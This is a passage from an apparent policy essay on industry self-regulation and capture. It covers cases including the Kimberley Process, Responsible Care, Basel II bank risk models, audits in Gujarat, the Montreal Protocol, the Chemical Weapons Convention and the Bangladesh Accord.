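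Zerouki told JCK that treaties never use the term "state actors" and that the scheme should adopt the UN's phrase "non-state armed groups". This argument is weak because the two phrases cover different people, and other wording was available, such as "public security forces" in the 2018 proposal her organisation had supported. Her argument about authority is better, because governments built the scheme to control trade, and a committee of governments is badly placed to judge its members' armies, especially if the accused member has a veto.

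The trade body most likely retreated to the African producers' text because it wanted something that could pass. The producers would not accept the stronger version, and their association said it had drafted its own carefully to avoid touching on sovereignty. The trade body may also have wanted to avoid offending governments that its members depend on for mining licences and supplies, though there is no direct evidence for this.

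Past cases give a rough idea of how far the Dubai text would have extended the scheme. It would have covered abuses by private guards at large mines, and diamonds that Wagner mercenaries traded in the Central African Republic if those diamonds were linked to the violence the text described. It would not have covered Russia's army in Ukraine or the soldiers at Marange, the worst case in the scheme's history.

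### Whether the endorsement was cheap

An industry can gain credit for endorsing a rule that it expects others to veto. The toy model used earlier for a firm's decision can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that a wider definition would cost the industry 20 if governments adopted it, that endorsing it would bring a reputational gain worth 5 whether or not they did, and that the chance of adoption is 5 per cent. The expected cost is 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is less than the gain of 5, so the industry endorses the definition. If adoption were certain, the industry would refuse, unless it feared a law whose expected cost was at least 15. If Merket was right that everyone knew the Dubai text would fail, the council risked little by supporting it.

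Zerouki said she was "full of hope" and thought the talks had come extremely close. Some independent evidence supports her sincerity. Kele Mafole of the World Diamond Council chaired the subgroup on the definition, and the civil society coalition, which had little reason to flatter the industry, thanked Mafole for bringing the words "systematic or widespread violence" close to consensus.

Even if governments had adopted the wider definition, it might also have placed little burden on the largest companies. De Beers mines in Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Canada, where rules against armed violence would rarely affect it. The rules would mostly affect diggers, traders and governments in more violent places. Participants would also still have to agree that particular stones were conflict diamonds, and the coalition predicted that somebody would veto any such finding. The participants had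 managed to act against the Central African Republic in 2013, but a government with allies would be much safer from such action.

The council's endorsement is therefore weak evidence that it would accept costly rules, but it is good evidence against the simplest version of capture, in which the industry keeps the definition narrow. Daniel Carpenter's test for capture requires an industry to have acted effectively to move policy its own way, and here the industry publicly asked for a change and did not get it. A more complicated version of capture is still possible, because some of the governments that vote also own diamond companies. Russia's veto protects both Alrosa and its army, and an outsider cannot easily tell which mattered more.

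### Shipowners and the climate rule that states postponed

Shipping is a recent parallel. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft net-zero framework. It would limit how much greenhouse gas large ocean-going ships emit per unit of energy and charge ships that exceed the limits. The International Chamber of Shipping, whose member associations represent more than 80 per cent of the world's merchant fleet, supported the framework, but some large shipowners, several of them Greek, did not.

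The chamber seems to have wanted to replace a patchwork of rules. The European Union already charged ships for their emissions, and owners who trade everywhere preferred one global system to several regional ones. They also wanted to know which fuels would be profitable before they ordered ships that last for decades.

Governments met in October 2025 to vote on adopting the framework. The United States opposed it and threatened its supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and trade penalties. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. The motion needed only a simple majority, whereas adopting the framework would have required two-thirds.

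The IMO can vote, unlike the Kimberley Process, so a single objector could not have stopped the rule. A powerful state could still assemble a majority for delay, against the wishes of the main industry body. Majority voting would have prevented a single member from blocking reform of the diamond scheme, but it would not have protected the scheme from that kind of pressure.

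## What happens when firms grade themselves or pay their own auditors

Most diamond firms certify themselves under the System of Warranties, and the rest choose and pay their own auditors. Nobody knows how many false warranties this produces, because there are no independent figures to compare them with. Researchers have better evidence on American chemical plants, German banks and factories in Gujarat, India, where they could compare firms inside and outside a scheme, or reports with what later turned out to be true.

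### Responsible Care

Canadian chemical companies started Responsible Care in 1985, soon after the Bhopal disaster, and chemical makers elsewhere adopted it. The American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made it a condition of membership in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

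According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the six codes that members had to follow contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form. No outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

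*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) discusses two ways a scheme like this can go wrong. Dirty firms may join to hide among clean ones (adverse selection), and firms that have joined may stop making an effort (moral hazard). *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham 1994), a study of the chemical industry in Australia, had already pointed to collective action problems in the programme.

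King and Lenox tested for both problems with federal data on toxic releases from 3,606 American plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Companies that were dirty for their branch were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half, and the pace picked up after 1990, but mainly among companies outside the programme.

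The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between plants, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. But that test could only use the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it had little power to detect an effect. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier.

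Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for the fact that firms choose whether to join. They used the circumstances of a company's other plants as a factor that made the company more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might give the whole company a reason to join without directly affecting pollution at its Louisiana plant. The method fails if what Dow learns in New Jersey makes it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana.

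In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of progress. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found an increase in only some tests. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme did not reduce pollution than that it raised pollution by a sixth.

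The programme may have done much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, also found a reduction, but of only 0.66 per 100 plants, or roughly 15 per cent from the same starting point.

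If both results are right, companies that graded themselves became safer but not cleaner. This fits the reputation motive, since an explosion makes the news and also destroys the company's own property, while few people notice a slow improvement in routine emissions. Self-grading seems to do the least harm where the firm would suffer from a failure anyway.

Membership also had a benefit unrelated to public opinion. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, found that members had fewer planned inspections (those not triggered by a plant's recent record) from the federal workplace safety agency, and possibly more lenient ones. The overall chance of an inspection did not fall, but officials seem to have treated membership as a sign of good behaviour at a time when nobody was checking it.

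### Outside certification arrives

The industry accepted part of the criticism. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council responded to new work by Lenox by saying that the council had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 the council required outside certification of every member's management system and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

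In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King writes that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. He also writes that a federal report said his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

Two later studies compared members and non-members before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but they probably would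 have detected a large one.

One likely reason is what the auditors examined. According to an earlier draft, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), they checked that a company had procedures for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress, but not that its emissions were below any particular level. A company could therefore pass an honest audit and pollute as much as before.

By 2002, government rules also covered 75 per cent of the activities that Responsible Care had originally required, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Plants outside the programme therefore had to do most of the same things, so certification could add less.

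Audits of management systems are sometimes useful, though. The council modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues note that the two most systematic comparisons of plants with and without ISO 14001 certification found larger pollution cuts at the certified plants, but that another study found no link between certification and lower emissions.

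### How a bank's estimate sets its own requirement

Bank capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from many countries, agrees on minimum capital levels that governments then write into law. Its first accord, in 1988, put loans into a few broad categories, so a loan to a shaky company needed as much capital as a loan to a solid one. Critics complained that this rewarded banks for lending to riskier companies, which pay more interest.

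The second accord, Basel II, took effect in Germany in 2007 and let banks choose between two methods. Under the standard method, a loan to a company without an outside credit rating kept a fixed risk weight of 100 per cent. Under the other, the bank estimated the chance that the borrower would default within a year, and a formula turned that estimate into a risk weight. Under the accord's text, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the bank must hold capital of at least 8 per cent of the loan multiplied by its risk weight.

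The effect on a €1 million loan follows from the risk weights in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a reprint of an annex to the accord. The weights are for a large corporate borrower, a loan term of two and a half years and a loss of 45 per cent if the borrower defaults.

| Reported chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 92.32% | €73,856 |
| 0.50% | 69.61% | €55,688 |
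| 0.10% | 29.65% | €23,720 |
| 0.05% | 19.65% | €15,720 |

A bank that reports a 0.5 per cent chance of default when the true figure is 1 per cent cuts its capital requirement by €18,168, or about a quarter. It can then lend a third more on the same capital. The error is hard to catch on a single loan, because a borrower with a 1 per cent chance of default will usually repay. The requirement rises most steeply with the estimated chance of default for the safest borrowers. Lowering an estimate from 0.10 to 0.05 per cent cuts the requirement by a third, and no supervisor could detect that difference without thousands of loans.

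### What German banks reported

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used the German central bank's loan register to see whether banks took advantage of this. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the model approach, and they made about half of the loans. A supervisor had to approve each model first. Banks had to show that they had used the model internally for at least three years, and they had to check it against actual defaults every year.

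Because the approvals took time, estimates that determined a bank's capital could be compared with estimates that did not yet affect it. For several years, the same bank had loans with both kinds of estimate. A company might also borrow from two banks, one in each position, that were both estimating its chance of defaulting within a year.

For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 per cent lower where the estimates affected capital requirements. At the typical level of risk, that cut the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. These loans were not safer, and defaults on them exceeded the banks' predictions in every year from 2008 to 2012. For loans still under the standard approach, the same banks' predictions were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

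Behn and colleagues calculate that if banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the model approach, an increase of 76 per cent. The calculation is rough, but the banks' estimates were clearly too low.

Bad luck in the financial crisis could explain some of the missed predictions, but not why two banks gave different estimates for the same company. The banks also charged more interest on the loans they had reported as safer, an average of 8.8 per cent against 7.9 per cent, which suggests that somebody in the bank knew the risk. Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. Banks underestimated risk most when they were short of capital, when a small change in a borrower's estimate saved the most capital, and when they were under the version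 of the rules that gave them the most discretion.

Nobody had to falsify a number for this to happen. The bias appeared in the estimates for new loans, not as a sudden drop when existing loans moved to the model approach. For loans made in the year after the reform, the estimates understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009 than for loans made in the year before, and by about 1 point more in 2010. Loan officers and modellers had probably become less eager to record bad news once it cost the bank money. The approved models were better than those awaiting approval at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, so a supervisor who tested only how they ranked borrowers would have judged them favourably.

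### Banks' influence on the accord, and the floor that followed

Big banks gained from Basel II at the expense of small ones. Only large banks could afford the systems that the model approach required, and the committee deliberately set capital requirements slightly lower on average under that approach to offset the cost. Behn and colleagues found that banks using the approach increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to other banks. By the definitions used here, capture is therefore a real possibility, even though the rules were long, technical and expensive to follow.

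Scholars dispute whether the banks brought this about. Ranjit Lall, a political scientist, argued in 2012 that the largest international banks reached the committee early, through their lobby group the Institute of International Finance, and got much of what they wanted before smaller banks were paying attention. Kevin Young, who studied the committee's dealings with lobbyists, found the same year that access was easy to get but often did not lead to influence. The accord gives some support to both views. The banks had wanted to use their own models of an entire portfolio's risk. The committee refused and wrote the formula itself, but it let the banks supply the inputs, and these were enough to bring the requirement down.

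In December 2017 the committee agreed an output floor as part of Basel III. A bank may still use its models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard approach would give. If a bank held only loans like the one in the table, each with a standard weight of 100 per cent, the floor would be €58,000 of capital per €1 million. Reporting 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent would still reduce its required capital by nearly €16,000, but reporting 0.1 per cent would reduce it no further. The floor limits what a bank can gain from optimistic estimates, but it does not make those estimates more accurate.

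Regulators are phasing in the floor slowly. In March 2020 the committee postponed the start by a year, and its timetable sets the floor at 65 per cent in 2026 and the full 72.5 per cent in 2028. The European Union's 2024 law is slower, requiring 55 per cent in 2026 and 72.5 per cent in 2030, and Britain chose to start in January 2027. The committee's rulebook, as BIS published it in August 2026, still lets banks choose between the standard approach and their own estimates.

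### The auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state's pollution board. Companies also commonly hire and pay their own financial auditors, credit rating agencies and food safety certifiers, and the arrangement is the same when an AI developer selects and pays its outside evaluators.

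The Gujarat system had strict rules. Auditors needed a new licence every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences over inaccurate reports. The board could close a plant or cut off its electricity. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

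*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a different audit system that the researchers persuaded the board to try. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had chosen at random, and the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings, arriving unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate to 52,500 for the most accurate.

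Near the end of that year, the engineers also made secret checks at plants under the old system. In 29 per cent of cases, the auditor had reported a reading below the legal limit when the true reading was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a false reading of this kind, which brings the rate to about 6 per cent.

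Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The difference remained when the researchers compared each firm only with itself. The same firms reported accurately on plants under the new system and falsely on plants under the other, so the new system had not simply attracted more honest people.

The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to lose from an accurate report because the board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

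The experiment covered only small and medium-sized plants in one state for two years, and about three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year. Plants knew the date of the auditor's visit and could run their filters that day. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure how much random assignment, central payment or re-checking would have achieved alone. They have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year.

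### Why the repairs need each other

Duflo and colleagues argue that each change would have been weak without the others, and some invented numbers show why. An auditor gains from a false report if

f + s > dD,

where f is the future business that a pleased client brings, s is the money saved by skipping measurements, d is the chance of exposure and D is what exposure would cost. Suppose that f = 10, s = 5, d = 0.02 and D = 50. The left side is 15 and the right side is 1, so the auditor cheats.

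Assigning auditors at random removes f, the income from clients drawn by a reputation for leniency, but the auditor still skips the measurements because doing so saves 5 and risks an expected loss of only 1. Re-checking without random assignment might raise d, the chance of being caught, to 0.2. The expected loss would then be 10, still less than the gain of 15, because f remains. With both changes, the gain is 5 and the expected loss is 10, so the auditor does better by being honest. A fee that covers the cost of the work also helps because it gives the auditor more to lose.

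Self-reporting becomes a problem when a favourable number is worth money to whoever produces it and no one is likely to check it against the truth. The German banks produced their own estimates for all their loans, but the estimates were biased only where a low figure let them hold less capital. Responsible Care's members probably prevented some accidents even though they graded themselves.

Hiring an outside auditor moves this problem to the auditor if the firm can switch to another one. In practice, the firm usually both chooses and pays the auditor. The Gujarat trial changed both arrangements, so it doesn't show which does more harm. The reasoning above suggests that letting the firm choose does, because an auditor paid a fixed fee from a central pool would still want the firm to choose it again.

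Sanctions are necessary, but they did little without reliable audits. Gujarat's board could already close plants and strike off auditors under the old system, yet it considered the audits too unreliable to act on. Once the reports improved, the existing penalties were enough to make plants cut pollution. Under Responsible Care's certification, an auditor's findings about emissions had no comparable consequences for the company, which may be why it achieved so little.

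Of these repairs, only the Gujarat package has good evidence of improving both the reports and the underlying behaviour. It was fairly cheap, at about 21,000 rupees more per audit (just over $400 at the time) plus the re-checks. It also depended on a public authority that could impose it. The factories did not volunteer to give up choosing their auditors, and in a separate case their industry had asked the High Court to abolish the audits.

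## Industry-backed agreements that worked, and what larger samples show

Unlike the factory owners in Gujarat, some industries have publicly supported agreements that demanded a lot of them. Chemical companies backed one treaty that phased out a major product and another that lets foreign inspectors into their plants. Clothing brands signed a contract that let unions take them to arbitration. These agreements worked, which suggests that firms' support does not reliably predict weak rules.

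### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but meanwhile it lobbied for delay.

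Consumer companies moved first. Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its aerosols in 1975, others followed, and American regulators then banned most such uses, but European governments did not. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) estimates that the ban lost American producers about 20 per cent of the world market, so DuPont knew how much a law in one country could hurt it. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, the company helped to organise a trade alliance against them. The threat of regulation faded under the Reagan administration, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. Its scientists had already identified several, but each was either too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

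In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had yet established the cause, but environmental groups demanded immediate cuts in CFCs and EPA officials spoke publicly of an 85 per cent reduction. In mid-1986 two DuPont scientists found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. One of them, Joe Steed, believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont came out in favour of international limits that September.

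DuPont still wanted mild rules and preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required CFCs to be cut by half by about 2000, and DuPont supported it as better than a faster American law. Then in March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, although the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that substitutes for key uses were at least five years away.

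### Trade limits and rules that could tighten

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) discouraged countries from staying outside it by restricting their trade with members. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993, and later restricted products containing CFCs. A non-member was exempt only if the members found that it was complying with the treaty's rules. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. Every country has now ratified the treaty.

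Members can also tighten the schedule for a listed chemical without negotiating a new treaty. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The decision binds all members, including those who voted against it, normally after six months. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country accepts or refuses for itself, but a country that refuses counts as a non-member for that chemical and faces the trade limits.

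Governments used this flexibility almost at once. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. DuPont had endorsed a treaty that required a 50 per cent cut, but nine years after the signing, the treaty banned production in developed countries. That was less than half the shortest transition period the company had wanted.

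### How much profit explains

CFCs were a poor business by 1986, with too many factories and prices that had not risen in real terms for a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors could make them. If customers needed only 40 per cent as much of the substitutes but paid five times the price, revenue would double. No company could create that market alone, because customers would keep buying CFCs as long as anyone sold them.

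This is good evidence that DuPont stood to gain, but profit does not fully explain the treaty. The company knew about several substitutes by 1980, yet it still fought regulation and shelved the research. By 1986 a law had become much more likely. Profit does explain why DuPont preferred a worldwide limit to an American one, and why it later wanted every country to join. Writing for DuPont in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas urged all nations to ratify the treaty faster.

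The profits also fell short of DuPont's hopes. Congress taxed the windfall that producers would otherwise have earned as CFCs became scarce. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned the process so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont's CFC substitute.

The industry had most success in protecting HCFCs, substitutes that damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. In 1990 governments set only a voluntary goal of ending HCFC use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. In 1995 they agreed on 2020 for developed countries, with ten more years for servicing existing equipment. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that companies influenced what governments thought feasible because they controlled the research, and some of their experts sat on the UN panel that assessed the technology. Greenpeace complained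 in *Du Pont* that the treaty protected the industry's profits by letting developing countries use obsolete chemicals for longer. On HCFCs, at least, there is a reasonable case for weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since the treaty was still much better than no treaty.

Because the companies disagreed with one another, their advice was less dangerous here than under Basel II, where banks supplied the risk estimates that set their own capital requirements. Producers of methyl chloroform, a solvent, lobbied to keep it out of the treaty in 1990. They lost, partly because electronics firms had shown they could manage without such solvents. Falkner also describes how Hoechst, a German company that got only 0.5 per cent of its turnover from CFCs, offered to stop making them by 1995, while its British and French competitors wanted more time.

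### Checking the treaty against the air

The world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, the Ozone Secretariat reported after the members met in Kigali in November 2026. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010.

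The size of the ozone hole in any one year depends heavily on the weather, so the level of ozone-depleting chemicals is a better measure. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that this level has fallen by about a third over Antarctica. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. These dates come from a 2022 assessment. The next full one is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

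Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own production and trade, as they do in the Kimberley Process, but scientists can check the totals by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although no country admitted to making it. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. There is no comparable check for diamonds, because a smuggled stone looks like any other once it has a certificate.

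Measuring a problem doesn't guarantee that governments will act on it. Observed levels of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls, do not match what governments report. In Kigali, members agreed to encourage voluntary data sharing and asked for more analysis, but could not agree on stronger licensing and reporting.

The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use up as ingredients for other products. Its drafters assumed only 0.5 per cent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, estimate that these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reports that governments discussed the problem for hours without reaching a decision.

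### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients for these weapons also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes and to make mustard gas. Inspectors therefore need access to civilian plants as well as arsenals.

American chemical companies once lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons, but they later refused to make a new generation of these weapons for the army and helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention. One likely reason is that Agent Orange, the toxic herbicide several of them had made for the Vietnam War, had damaged their reputation. There was also public pressure, and Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, credits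 civil society with actively supporting the negotiations.

Companies worried most about trade secrets. An inspector who can tell whether a plant has made a nerve agent might also learn how it makes a profitable pesticide. Governments and companies therefore held trial inspections before the treaty was finished, and a 1992 report of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, lists an Australian paper on one of them. *Industry strongly supports CWC*, an American fact sheet from the ratification debate, says the industry helped draft the inspection procedures and the protections for confidential information, and tested the procedures independently. The chemical makers' trade body took pride in this, saying "we helped write the provisions".

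The resulting compromise limits inspectors' time on site, binds them to confidentiality rules, and lets a plant shield equipment that has no bearing on compliance. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1993 that some conflict between verification and secrecy was unavoidable, but that companies could reduce the risk to their secrets by preparing for inspections.

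Other American businesses were less happy. At a 1997 hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, opponents argued that inspections would burden business and help foreign competitors spy. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* lists legal liability and the cost of compliance among companies' other worries.

The large chemical companies had a strong commercial reason to accept these costs. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the American trade association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. In 2008 the International Council of Chemical Associations, the industry's global body, was still asking for controls that applied to everyone,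 to keep competition fair.

Inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and member governments fund the organisation. Governments declare their relevant plants and the OPCW selects which to visit, so no company chooses or pays its inspector. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, roughly one for every twenty of the about 5,000 plants liable to inspection.

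The convention probably cost most companies little, because they had no chemical weapons to give up. It is therefore weak evidence that an industry will endorse rules that reduce its sales, but much better evidence that companies will accept intrusive inspection by a body they don't control, if the inspectors protect company secrets and competitors face the same rules.

The inspection system has limits. Any member can request a surprise "challenge" inspection of another, but none has done so. American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate insisted that no samples leave the country. The worst breaches have come from governments, not companies. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. But in 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, over Russia's objection. Russia could have blocked the suspension alone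 if the decision had required consensus, as decisions in the Kimberley Process do.

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons stockpiles, which had once totalled about 72,000 tonnes. Most of the credit belongs to governments, which had made the weapons and paid to destroy them, so this result does not show how well the industry inspections work. No one has a good estimate of how many illegal weapons programmes those inspections have deterred.

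### Two responses to Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Unions had already proposed a binding safety agreement for Bangladesh, but it needed four companies to take effect, and only PVH and Tchibo had signed by the end of 2012. After the collapse, rescuers and reporters found well-known labels in the rubble. Within weeks dozens of brands signed a similar agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, although the repairs were no cheaper than before.

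Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies objected to the legal liability and founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead in July 2013. Both schemes were to last five years. They inspected factories, published the results and cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs.

The Accord and the Alliance differed mainly in who could enforce the brands' promises. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the Accord's steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The brands paid for the scheme in proportion to their purchases, but the Accord hired the engineers, so no brand or factory chose its own. Each brand also had to agree prices or other terms that let its suppliers afford the repairs. If it did not, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the award. The Alliance's board had company representatives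 and outside members, and it could expel a company. Unions had no equal vote and no right to take a company to arbitration.

The Accord covered 2.5 million workers. Its inspectors had reviewed 1,800 facilities that supplied more than 200 brands and had identified over 118,500 hazards by December 2017, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. By late 2018 factories had fixed about 90 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections. When the Alliance closed that December, it reported 93 per cent across more than 600 factories, 428 of which had finished all their main repairs.

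On this measure the company-led scheme did as well as the binding one, which counts against the view that only binding agreements work. But the two schemes were not independent. They used similar safety standards and shared several hundred factories, and the Alliance's members knew that critics would compare them with the Accord. Both schemes also dropped factories that would not cooperate, which raised the average for those that remained. Completion rates therefore cannot show what the Alliance would have done without the Accord.

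About 1,500 other factories came under neither scheme, and the government supervised their repairs, which went much more slowly. This suggests that pressure from foreign buyers mattered, whether or not it was legally binding. The comparison is imperfect, because many of these factories were smaller or poorer and had no large foreign customer to press them.

### What the arbitration clause achieved

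Two global unions, IndustriALL and UNI, began arbitration against two brands in 2016. They argued that the brands had neither made suppliers meet repair deadlines nor helped them pay for the repairs. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it could hear the claims, according to Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions. One brand settled that December and the other in January. Confidentiality terms keep both brands' names secret.

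The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Unions reach second settlement under Bangladesh Accord with an apparel brand* reports that the second brand agreed to pay $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for supply-chain workers. The repair money comes to about $13,000 a factory, which would pay for little structural strengthening. Still, IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* quotes a union official saying that such a settlement would have been "unthinkable" before the Accord. The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* reports that the brands had met all the terms by July 2018.

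Two settlements among more than 200 brands may mean that most brands complied, or that unions could not afford more cases. Lawyers represented the unions for free in both cases. The clause probably also influenced brands that never faced a claim, but there is no way to count them.

Maquila Solidarity Network and Worker Rights Consortium, two of the NGOs that signed the Accord as witnesses, credited it in *Bangladesh Accord* with helping to avert further fires and collapses. They had an interest in its success, but the amount of repair work makes the claim plausible. Hepburn (2017) also found significant progress on electrical and fire hazards under the initiatives.

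The Accord's Bangladeshi operation passed in June 2020 to the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council. According to International Accord's *RSC*, the council inherited the staff, offices and inspections. Factory owners, who had no seat on the Accord's committee, now share the council's board equally with brands and unions. The inspected firms therefore now help run the inspections, which could lead to capture, although no evidence here shows that it has weakened them. Brands and unions kept a separate binding contract with arbitration, the International Accord of 2021, and have since extended the model to Pakistan.

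The council still inspects and publishes progress reports, now every quarter. According to International Accord's *Bangladesh factories*, the method for calculating repair rates changed in January 2026, so a rise or fall across that date may reflect the new method.

### Why famous cases mislead

The regimes discussed so far are all well known, several of them because of how they turned out. Choosing such cases, which statisticians call selecting on the outcome, can make industry support look either damning or harmless.

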